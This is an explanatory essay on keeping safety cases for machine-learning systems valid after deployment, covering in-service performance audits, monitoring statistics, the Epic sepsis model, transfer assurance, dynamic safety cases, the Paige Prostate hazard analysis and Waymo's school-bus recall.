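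Adelard expects that recovery will usually mean handing over to a person, and distinguishes three roles. A person *in command* asks the AI to do specified tasks, and the AI acts only on request. A person *in the loop* approves all or key decisions. A person *on the loop* supervises and intervenes when necessary. Adelard considers a person in the loop the most realistic option for nuclear sites, with a person in command for more critical uses or while staff get used to a new system. It acknowledges that requiring a person's approval may not suit systems that make rapid decisions.

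Approval is useful only if the person approving an output can recognise a wrong answer. Adelard points out that some errors have no visible symptoms because the output is plausible, and that current AI cannot give a meaningful explanation of its answers. It therefore asks for records that let operators investigate a result, controls that let them correct it or return to an earlier state, and a clear division of responsibilities.

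It also expects operators to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves. They will find it hard to keep this ability if the AI does the work every day and they seldom practise. Adelard mentions an arrangement in which the operator still makes the decision and the AI raises an alert when its output differs from that decision. This avoids much of the problem because the operator stays in practice, and a wrong AI output leads to a second look instead of immediate action. The arrangement suits inspections and diagnoses, but not a car that has to brake within a second.

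## How is performance measured once the system is in service?

Engineers measure performance in service by finding the correct answers for a sample of real cases and counting the errors. The correct answers are hard to get. Every image in a verification test comes with a label, but in operation the correct answer may arrive months late, exist only for an unrepresentative sample, or never arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the delay. A bank may confirm a fraud only after a customer reports it, and it learns of a loan default only months after making the loan.

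In a clinic, the cases with known answers are mostly the ones that somebody had a reason to check. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 biopsies, of which 100 contain cancer, and marks 90 of the 100 as suspicious. Pathologists examine every suspicious case closely but re-examine only one in ten of the others. On average they will find one of the ten missed cancers, so the hospital knows of 91 cancers and the classifier seems to have caught 99% of them. The true figure is 90%. If the pathologists chose the re-examined cases at random, engineers can correct the estimate by counting each one ten times:

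90 / (90 + 10 × 1) = 90%

If the pathologists chose the cases that looked odd to them, no simple weighting will work. A patient whose cancer everyone missed may not return for years.

When a car's software misses a stop sign, it leaves no record. Comparing its detections with a map can reveal the miss if the map shows the sign, but maps are least reliable where signs are new. If the driver brakes, it may be to correct the miss or just to slow for traffic. False detections are easier to find, because the car brakes for no reason and the driver complains. Without an audit, a manufacturer therefore tends to know more about false detections than about misses, which are usually more dangerous.

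### How many cases an audit needs

In an audit, people label a random sample of cases from service and compare the labels with the model's outputs. The size of the sample depends on how small a change the engineers want to detect. Suppose a classifier had an error rate of 1% in verification, and the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The usual approximation gives

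n = (1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98))² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 790

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm target and the 80% detection target. With these values, the hospital needs about 800 labelled cases, in which it would expect 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 13 or more errors, it will have about a 6% chance of a false alarm and about an 81% chance of detecting the rise. The false-alarm chance is slightly above the 5% target because errors come in whole numbers.

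Detecting an increase in rarer errors takes a larger sample. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 8,000 cases. The stop-sign car may miss one sign in 200, and detecting a rise to one in 100 takes about 1,600 signs. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, somebody would have to check the recordings of 8,000 miles of driving. They would also have to find the signs without relying on the detector, or they would overlook the ones it missed.

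An average over 800 cases can also hide a problem in a small group, as it did with the snowy signs after quantisation. If 5% of the sample are children, the audit includes only 40 of them. Engineers who want to measure performance on children separately need to sample children at a higher rate and give each one less weight in the overall figure.

### Checking every month

A hospital that repeats its audit every month will probably raise a false alarm sooner or later. If nothing has changed and each audit uses fresh cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

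1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The hospital can divide its 5% among the twelve audits, but each would then need about 1,450 cases to keep the same power.

The problem also arises if engineers keep adding cases to one running total and test it after each addition. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard statistical bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that rate when they tested the data once, but when they tested repeatedly as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of runs with a false alarm quickly passed 10%. Dividing the permitted 10% among all the tests prevents this but makes each test needlessly weak, because successive tests share most of their data.

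Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% lower bound on the error rate has a 5% chance of being too high at one moment chosen in advance. A confidence sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever being too high, however often engineers look. The price is a somewhat wider margin at each moment. The method has three steps:

1. From labelled development data, engineers calculate an upper bound on the model's original error rate.
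2. They add the largest increase they are willing to tolerate.
3. As labels arrive from service, they update the lower bound on the current error rate and raise an alarm if it passes the total from step 2.

In one simulation, 1,000 development cases gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, and the tolerated increase was 5 points. If the measured error rate had been 10%, the alarm would have gone off once the lower bound exceeded 17.5%.

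The test responds to harmful changes rather than to any change. With a network that reads handwritten digits, it found that only shifting the digits to one side was consistently harmful, although to a person this is arguably the mildest distortion. The method also works when labels arrive late or in batches, but the alarm is then delayed too.

If a system drifts, however, a long good record can hide a recent decline, because the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose a model makes errors in 1% of its first 10,000 cases and then in 5%. The average does not reach 2% until about 3,300 cases later. Engineers can avoid this by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This scheme will eventually raise false alarms, and it guarantees only that they will be at least 1/δ steps apart on average, where δ is the false-alarm probability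 of each test. To keep false alarms at least 10,000 cases apart on average, engineers would have to set δ at 0.01%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related scheme that detects larger increases in error sooner.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because labels are expensive, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of its labelled development images. Engineers find the confidence level that the classifier exceeds on 90% of those images, say 0.70. If it exceeds 0.70 on only 82% of the images in service, they estimate that its accuracy has fallen to 82%. In the paper's tests, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those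 of earlier methods.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. The unlabelled images can reveal changes in the inputs, but not in how the inputs relate to the correct answers. In an invented example, 100 of the 1,000 patients in a clinic's development data have a disease. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 80 of these patients and of 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The model diagnoses the disease whenever the shadow is present, so it misses 20 cases and wrongly diagnoses 90 healthy patients, an error rate of 11%. In service, the share of X-rays with the shadow rises from 17% to 31%. The table gives three possible explanations.

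| What happened | What stayed the same | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|
| The disease became more common, rising from 10% to 30% of patients | How often sick and healthy patients have the shadow | 13% |
| Doctors began to refer more patients with the shadow | How likely a patient with the shadow is to be sick | 18% |
| A new X-ray machine adds the shadow to some healthy patients' images | The patients | 25% |

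The model's outputs are the same in all three cases, so engineers who want an error rate have to find out which explanation is true from another source, such as the hospital's equipment records.

Leest and colleagues tested what happens when engineers assume the wrong explanation for a change in the data. Their model predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They used two estimators of its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses on a scale from 0 to 1. One assumes that the users have changed, and the other assumes that the way the data is recorded has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimator and of assuming that nothing has changed.

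| What really changed | Assume no change | Assume the users changed | Assume the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A software fault recorded half the users as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well when its assumption was true, but was worse than no estimator when it was false. When both changes occurred, neither estimator helped. Leest and colleagues recommend that engineers record faults in the data pipeline, reproduce them on old labelled data, and then adjust for changes in the users.

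### How the estimates do in recent tests

The errors in recent tests of performance estimation are too large for most safety requirements. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with nine existing ones on 18 sets of shifted images. The average error was 12.3 percentage points for plain average confidence and about 8.5 for Garg and colleagues' method. The best method, which also uses a general-purpose image model, averaged 6.5 points, ranging from about 2 to 12 depending on the images. A monitor with an error of 6.5 points cannot detect a rise in error rate from 1% to 2%, though it might detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 60%.

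On medical images, the accuracy of performance estimates depends on how the data change. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) estimated the accuracy of classifiers for chest X-rays. The average error was 0.7 points on new images from the same source and 5 points on images from other sources. All the methods performed poorly when the researchers changed how common the disease was, as happens in hospitals during flu season. The researchers also trained a model on images where white bars at the edges usually indicated disease. When they made the bars misleading, the estimates fell less than the true performance did, and the model was still fairly confident in its wrong answers.

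In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the inputs change but their relation to the correct answers does not. They train a second classifier to tell development data from service data and use it to give more weight to the development cases that resemble current ones. They then recalibrate the model's confidence on the weighted cases. In the presentation *Confidence-based monitoring*, Kivimäki (2025) reported that this method beat several others on more than 900 combinations of models and US census data. It would still give a wrong performance estimate for the new X-ray machine.

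Alarms about shifted inputs do not reliably show whether performance has changed. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two X-ray classifiers in a way that could not affect the diagnoses they were studying. A monitor of those features raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor of the outputs never did.

A few true labels can make the estimates much safer. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a method for this in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. A second model labels a large number of cases, and engineers use a small number of true labels to correct its bias. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the second model on 8% of the unlabelled cases. On 100 cases with true labels, the deployed model made 5 errors, but judging by the second model's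 labels it would seem to have made 7. The second model therefore overstates the error rate by 2 points, and the corrected estimate is

8% + (5% − 7%) = 6%

The correction needs no assumption about how good the second model is, and engineers can combine it with a confidence sequence. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination on an image classifier while gradually adding noise, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone. A monitor without any true labels never raised an alarm during the test.

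The gain depends on how good the second model is. In a similar test on a language model, the alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone, at step 528 with a weak second model, and at step 461 with a strong one. These tests also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. A car manufacturer would probably want a lower limit, which would delay every alarm.

### A sepsis model in four health systems

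Tests of a widely used sepsis prediction model in service at hospitals in the United States have had uneven results. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that when outside researchers checked this first version, its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the model did worse than chance in at least one test.

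Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on about 227,000 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025, at four health systems that had all adjusted the model before using it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that it would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

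| Health system | Threshold score | AUROC | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 43 |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but its performance varied between them. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. At Michigan's own threshold, the model flagged roughly 800 of the 1,345 patients who developed sepsis and about 5,300 who did not. The study compares hospitals rather than years, so it provides evidence that the model transfers poorly between hospitals but not that its performance declines over time.

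The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour unless a blood count was available, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, or about 580 patients. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases. Doctors may well have recognised most of these patients on arrival without the model, but a safety case that cites the 60% should state which patients it covers.

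The last two columns of the table evaluate the same alerts, the first by patient over a whole hospital stay and the second by comparing each score with what happened in the next four hours. A nurse responding at Michigan would find one patient about to develop sepsis for every 69 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for several hours would reduce the burden.

Even the correct answers are uncertain here, because they depend partly on what doctors do. A patient counts as having sepsis only if, among other things, staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, which would help make the alert count as correct. An alert may also lead to early treatment that prevents organ damage, and the case then counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis rate stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, so the first effect was probably not large.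 When they compared the alerts with the moment doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Hospitals can't rely on the vendor's performance figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models had lower and more variable AUROC in independent studies than in the company's reports. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

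### Safety performance indicators

Engineers have to decide which numbers from an audit matter to the safety case. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses *safety performance indicators* for this. Each indicator is a measure with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measure crosses the threshold, engineers have evidence that the claim is false, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Total miles driven is not a safety performance indicator, because no value of it would contradict a claim.

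One claim about the stop-sign car is that it misses no more than one stop sign in 200. The indicator could be the share of mapped signs that the car passed without detecting, with a threshold of 0.5%. A single car provides too little data. A car that misses one sign per 1,000 miles on average will still miss three or more in about 8% of 1,000-mile stretches by chance. If 100 such cars each drive 1,000 miles, the expected total is 100 misses, and the probability of 130 or more by chance is only about 0.2%.

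Another claim might be that the driver gets at least five seconds' warning before visibility becomes too poor for the cameras. The indicator would be the share of alerts that gave less warning than this, which engineers could calculate from the car's records. They could have used such an indicator to find late alerts like those in the Tesla investigation without waiting for a crash.

Indicators like these could supply some of the evidence missing under G6.7, the 2021 AMLAS claim that the behaviour observed in operation stays safe. But a good value may only mean the measurement has failed. For example, if the map is out of date, any new signs the car misses will not be counted.

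### What failure-free operation proves

A manufacturer may want to argue that its car is safe because it has driven a long way without an accident. The *rule of three* estimates how high the failure rate could still be after such a record. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is quite practical for the stop-sign requirement. If the car passes 600 different signs without missing any, its miss rate is probably below 3/600, or one in 200. Passing the same sign 600 times would be much weaker evidence because the trials would not be independent.

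For deaths, the numbers are far larger. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, it would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. A single death, even one that was simply bad luck, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

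Cars that customers already own can cover the distance much faster. If each of the 3.2 million Teslas in the federal investigation used the driving software for 86 miles, together they would cover 275 million miles. But drivers were supposed to supervise the software, so those miles test the two together.

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini offer a partial answer in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021). They point out that a manufacturer already has evidence from development and does not need to prove the car safe for its whole life before the first journey. The manufacturer can begin with limited use and expand it as long as nothing goes wrong. Their Bayesian approach combines earlier confidence with new evidence, and it is conservative because it assumes the worst about anything the earlier evidence does not settle.

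A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the development evidence justifies 90% confidence that the car's rate of fatal crashes is practically zero. Nothing is known about the other 10%. The worst possibility is then a rate low enough for the car to have survived so far but high enough to cause a crash soon. If x is the chance that such a bad car completes the miles already driven, and the manufacturer plans to drive a tenth as far again, the probability of a fatal crash in that next period is

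0.1x(1 − x^0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

After 10 million miles without a fatal crash, the risk of one in the next million miles is at most about 0.37%, whatever x is. For human drivers, at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, it is about 1.1%. The rule of three alone would have required 275 million miles.

The result depends heavily on the initial confidence. With 50% instead of 90%, the limit would be about 2.6%, more than twice the human figure. For a car that relies on a neural network, 90% confidence in a near-zero crash rate seems hard to justify when the evidence is mostly tests like those in the earlier stages of AMLAS. The calculation also covers only the next million miles, in similar conditions, but this matches the manufacturer's actual decision, which is whether to extend a trial a little further.

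### Why an update weakens the record

All these calculations assume that the system does not change. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson note in *Implementing requirements using ML* that some applications may involve weekly or even nightly updates. With weekly updates, Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would drive each version for only about 420,000 miles. If none of them had a fatal crash, the rule of three would show only that the fatal crash rate was below 3/420,000 per mile, which is about 650 times the human rate.

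Miles driven before an update still have some value as evidence. If the update changes only the colour of a warning light, the detector's record still applies, though the record of how drivers respond to warnings may not. A retrained detector is harder to judge. Engineers can run it on recorded drives and count its negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, as they would after quantisation. If they find very few, they have some reason to carry the old record over, but only for situations that appear in the recordings.

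In the conservative calculation, engineers can treat the old version's record as one reason for initial confidence in an updated version, but they also need evidence that the change did no harm, and they have to start counting miles again. A manufacturer that updates often will therefore depend more on pre-release tests and less on its driving record. It can keep some of that record by releasing safety-critical changes less often than cosmetic ones and by giving each new version to a small part of the fleet first.

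## What happens to the safety case when an assumption fails?

When an assumption fails, every claim that depends on it loses support, and engineers have to change the system, the argument or both. At first they usually know only that something is wrong, so they have to keep the system safe while they find out which assumption failed.

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose a manufacturer monitors the share of mapped stop signs that its cars pass without detecting, with a limit of 0.5%. In one week, its cars in one city pass 40,000 signs and miss 319 of them, or 0.8%. (The case is invented.)

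The engineers need to protect people before they know the cause. They could switch off automatic stopping in that city and tell the drivers, or have the cars brake at every stop sign on the map, even if the detector misses it. The second option keeps some protection for drivers who have come to rely on the function, but the cars will also brake for signs the city has removed. Either way, they should save the images, software versions and monitor readings, because a hasty update could make the fault impossible to reproduce.

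They then check whether the alarm is false. If the map is out of date, a removed sign counts as a miss, so someone has to look at the recordings. If the misses are real, their pattern may reveal the cause. Misses by only a few cars suggest dirty lenses or faulty computers, and misses that began on the day of a software update suggest the update. In this case, most of the misses involve signs with flashing lights around the edge, which the city has just started to install.

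| Type of sign | Passed | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38,300 | 115 | 0.3% |
| With flashing lights | 1,700 | 204 | 12% |

The failed assumption is that the city's signs look like those in the development data. The engineers now trace its effects through the safety case. The verification results are still true, but they no longer support the claim that the detector meets its requirements in this city, because none of the test images showed a sign with lights. The evidence that the car's computer runs the model correctly is unaffected. If the safety case also claims that a novelty monitor would catch unfamiliar signs, the engineers have to re-examine that claim, because the monitor raised no alarm.

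They can respond by restricting use, changing the system around the model, or retraining the model. A restriction might keep the car off every street with a flashing sign. It takes effect quickly and needs little new evidence, but it depends on an up-to-date record of where the signs are, and the city keeps installing more. Changing the system might mean permanently letting the map trigger braking, which leaves the model unchanged but requires new tests of the whole car. Retraining deals with the cause, but it takes longest and puts the most evidence in doubt.

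Manufacturers can restrict use first and make a lasting repair later. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, did this in two recalls in 2026. In one, its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, so Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy, according to an NHTSA recall notice. In the other, the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, so Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had new software, according to a second NHTSA notice.

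### Finding the stage to reopen

The cause of a failure determines how far back in AMLAS the engineers have to go.

| What went wrong | Example | First stage to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody identified the hazard | A diagnostic tool finds a cancer but marks the wrong tissue | Hazard analysis, then Stage 1 (scoping) |
| The model's requirement does not achieve its purpose | Cars meet three times as many stop signs as expected, so one miss in 200 is too many | Stage 2 (requirements) |
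| The data do not match the requirement | The requirement covers snowy signs, but few training images show them | Stage 3 (data) |
| The model learned badly from adequate data | The detector misses snowy signs despite thousands of examples | Stage 4 (learning) |
| The tests gave a false impression | Developers tuned the model on the verification images | Stage 5 (verification) |
| The platform or the rest of the system differs from what engineers assumed | A new software library delays the detector's output | Stage 6 (deployment) |

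The engineers should start at Stage 2 by revising the requirement for the stop-sign detector, even though the flashing signs look like a gap in the data. The requirement lists the conditions the detector has to cope with, such as rain and glare, but it doesn't include flashing lights. If the engineers only collect more images and retrain the model, it could pass verification without anyone testing it on the new signs. Paterson and colleagues describe the same order for failures found before release, with engineers first considering whether to change the robustness requirements and then gathering the data.

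If the model caused a failure, verification in Stage 5 also missed the fault. Even when the fault began elsewhere, the engineers need to ask why verification missed it, because the same weakness in the tests may have let other faults through.

### The transfer assurance process

Retraining creates a new model, and nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the data will affect it. Under current practice, engineers would therefore repeat all of AMLAS and write a new safety case. Picardi and colleagues propose *transfer assurance* to keep the work in proportion to the change. The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep much of a trained network fixed and retrain only some of its layers.

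The process has three stages:

1. In initial development, engineers follow AMLAS to produce the component and its safety case. They then derive monitors from the safety case and record the reason for each.
2. In change analysis, something triggers a review. People assess how the change affects the safety case, record their reasoning in a change impact report and choose an update strategy.
3. In redevelopment, developers retrain the model if necessary. Engineers repeat the affected parts of AMLAS, update the safety case, revise the monitors and put the new version into service.

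The second and third stages recur throughout the system's life. Either a monitor's alarm or a developer's wish to improve the model can trigger them. Improvements need the same review as faults because they can also invalidate evidence.

Picardi and colleagues do not expect anyone to automate the impact assessment, because it requires understanding both the safety case and the recorded reason for the monitor. In the example, the engineers would see from the record that the 0.5% limit came from an assumption of 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, so they would know to check that figure too.

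The update strategy may leave the model unchanged. If a new operating restriction keeps the car away from the conditions that caused the problem, engineers can narrow the safety case to match. If retraining is necessary, Picardi and colleagues want the developers to plan it together with the assurance work. For instance, a team might retrain only the last few layers because this could keep more of the old evidence usable, even if retraining the whole network would give slightly better accuracy.

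Picardi and colleagues give the example of a new subclass of object, and stop signs with lights would fit this description. Developers might collect a small set of new images and relabel some old ones. Engineers would have to justify how the developers collected the new images and the accuracy of the new labels, but they might not need to repeat their work on the historical data or the fixed part of the model. Developers would normally retrain on old and new images together, because a network trained only on new examples can lose what it learned from the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

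The updated safety case contains new assumptions, so it needs new monitors. For example, if all the new images show lights that flash once a second, nobody has evidence about faster ones. Engineers would add a check for the flash rate and record the reason for it. They would lift the temporary restriction once the retrained detector had passed its tests.

Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that the process gives engineers no guidance on whether to gather new data, label subclasses or restrict the scope when a model performs badly on one subclass.

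### Why unchanged layers do not preserve the evidence

Transfer assurance has a more serious gap. Picardi and colleagues had no strategy for assuring only part of a model trained in increments. To save work, engineers would have to show that the evidence for the unchanged part still holds, and keeping layers fixed does not show this.

Suppose the fixed layers reduce an image of a faded speed-limit sign to two features, with values of 2 and 1. The last layer gives each class a score by multiplying the features by its weights and adding the results:

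stop: 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2

speed limit: 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

The model correctly answers "speed limit". Developers then retrain the last layer on stop signs with lights, which changes the weights for "stop" to 1.3 and 0.1:

stop: 1.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.7

The features and the score for "speed limit" are unchanged, but the model now outputs "stop". A car could brake on an open road because its developers had improved its detection of a different sign.

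When a model is retrained, evidence that does not depend on its outputs is most likely to remain valid. This includes the hazard analysis and the records of how people collected and labelled the old images. The measured running time may also remain valid if the network keeps the same size and structure. Test results and mathematical proofs of robustness do not, because they apply to the old weights. Engineers must also repeat and check any quantisation.

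Rerunning the old tests takes fairly little work, since the images already have labels, and engineers can count the negative flips. This can reveal damage in situations that the old images cover. For the new signs, engineers need images that the developers have never used. The recordings that revealed the fault are no longer independent test data once they are used for training. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one miss in 200 requires testing 600 different signs with lights and finding no misses. If the city has only 150 of them, map-based braking may have to remain in place for some time.

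In 2025, Paterson and colleagues described this framework for through-life assurance as ongoing work. Until someone shows which results carry over from one model to the next, the cautious policy is to treat the retrained model's behaviour as new and reuse only the evidence about everything else.

### Dynamic safety cases

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases* in 2015. Engineers support the claims in a conventional safety case with evidence they finished before release. In a dynamic safety case, they also use data from operation to keep the argument up to date. Picardi and colleagues note that the three highlighted the need for such updates but did not consider how to make them for machine-learning components.

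Denney and Pai have since worked on machine learning in uncrewed aircraft that taxi using a neural network. Paterson and colleagues regard the resulting measures and recovery actions as a practical form of the dynamic safety case.

Suppose the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line of the taxiway, and a separate positioning system measures the same distance. As a recovery action, the aircraft slows down if the two differ by more than 1 metre, and stops and calls an operator if they differ by more than 2 metres. The safety case links these differences to the claim that the network's estimates are accurate enough for taxiing. One stop is weak evidence against the claim, but ten stops in a month at the same airport would be a good reason to withdraw it there. Taxiing suits this approach because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop safely.

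Software could do part of this work automatically. It could mark a claim as unsupported when a measure crosses its limit, find the claims that depend on that claim, and rerun tests. This would be much faster than waiting for a committee to meet, and a large fleet can repeat an error many times during that wait.

But software can follow only the links that engineers have recorded. If nobody recorded that the verification results depend on the camera's height, the software will keep those results in the safety case when the manufacturer fits the camera to a taller vehicle. It also cannot easily determine whether an alarm came from a new kind of sign, an old map or a broken monitor, which require different repairs. Picardi and colleagues are right to leave that judgement to people.

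A reasonable approach is to let software make the system more cautious by itself, for example by reducing speed or suspending a function, but to require human approval before anyone relaxes a restriction. An unnecessary restriction is inconvenient, and sometimes dangerous if it takes effect suddenly, but lifting a restriction by mistake exposes people to the original hazard.

### Eight hazards in a hospital

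One assumption that may fail is that the developers' list of hazards is complete and precise enough. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) checked the list for Paige Prostate, the system in the Articulate Pro trial, as used at one of the three hospitals. They traced the flow of information from biopsy to diagnosis and used a method called SHARD to ask, at each point, what would happen if an output were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. The team included people with clinical, machine-learning and safety backgrounds.

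They identified eight hazards and compared them with the developers' hazard log. The tissue map in the table is an overlay that fades out areas the software does not flag as suspicious.

| Hazard | Risk rating | Change since development |
|---|---|---|
| H1: misses cancer on a slide | Moderate | Risk unchanged, one control added |
| H2: reports cancer on a benign slide | Moderate | Risk unchanged, one control added |
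| H3: correctly reports cancer, but points to a benign spot | Minor | Risk reduced by the tissue map |
| H4: map marks only part of the tumour | Minor | More precise definition |
| H5: map marks the tumour and benign tissue | Moderate | More precise definition |
| H6: map marks only benign tissue | Minor | More precise definition |
| H7: grade differs from the pathologist's | Moderate | More precise definition |
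| H8: output arrives late | Minor | Unchanged |

The tissue map reduces the risk from H3 by showing all the suspicious areas, which discourages pathologists from concentrating on a single spot. In an earlier study without the map, the software correctly reported cancer but highlighted a benign spot, and a pathologist who had already made the right diagnosis changed it to benign. Jia and colleagues rate the severity of H3 as negligible based on experience so far, but they would have to raise that rating if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the tissue.

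Jia and colleagues judged that the control added for H1 and H2 did not reduce the overall risk, but only offset the risk that a privacy measure had added. The hospital wanted patients' identities removed before images went to the Paige system, so its staff had to match the results to the patients afterwards. A mismatch could give a patient with cancer somebody else's benign result. The hospital's IT specialists therefore built the new control, a *contextual launch*, which opens the results through a web address unique to each patient. The other two hospitals connected the software in different ways, so their risks may differ.

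Paterson and colleagues describe the outcome as "new hazardous conditions not identified during the design stages" and give H4 as an example. Jia and colleagues claim less in their comparison with the log, where they explain that H4 to H7 are more precise versions of one general hazard the developers had already listed, "false quantification and/or grading for cancer". Yet in their conclusion they also write that they found new hazards, which "cannot be identified in the development". Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers, so this is probably a difference in wording rather than a dispute about the facts.

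"Refined" describes the change to the log more accurately, because the log already included the general hazard, but the particular failures can reasonably be called "new". The version for Britain and Europe introduced the tissue map behind H4 to H6, which the version approved in the United States did not have. H7 arises because the hospital uses the detection and grading tools together. But the claim that nobody could have identified these hazards during development seems too strong, since anyone designing a tissue map can ask what would happen if it marked the wrong tissue.

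The safety case depends less on the wording than on whether the existing evidence covers the more precise hazard. A test of how often the software gives the right grade cannot show whether its map leaves out part of a tumour. If that test is the only evidence covering the general hazard, engineers need a new requirement and a new measure, just as they would for an unlisted hazard.

The risk ratings are less certain than the list of hazards. Jia and colleagues had too little operating data to calculate how often each hazard occurs, so they estimated the probabilities from experience. Their scale also defines a moderate risk as one where "non-serious injury" is possible, although they classify the severity of a missed cancer as death or permanent harm. The safety case is unfinished because its lowest-level claims still need evidence from the wider evaluation and the hospital's safety team.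 Two of the seven authors had worked for Paige, and one still did.

Jia and colleagues recommend collecting data on every hazard and recording why pathologists disagree with the software. The Articulate Pro trial has since supplied some of these data, including two cases of cancer in which the AI found nothing suspicious. The team could use these data to check the "low" probability it gave H1.

### Waymo and the school buses

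In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began to pass school buses that had stopped for children. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, normally flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from the side. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause.

The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, and deployed it widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

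Engineers might not have found a fault in either part alone, because the older feature had not caused this behaviour before and tests of the new predictions might have shown only an improvement. In AMLAS terms, this was a failure of integration after an update, which is why engineers have to repeat Stage 6 for every new version. A test scenario with a stopped bus and a waiting car could have exposed the problem.

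Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past it. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause, but by then the problem was public. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about one incident (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other incidents.

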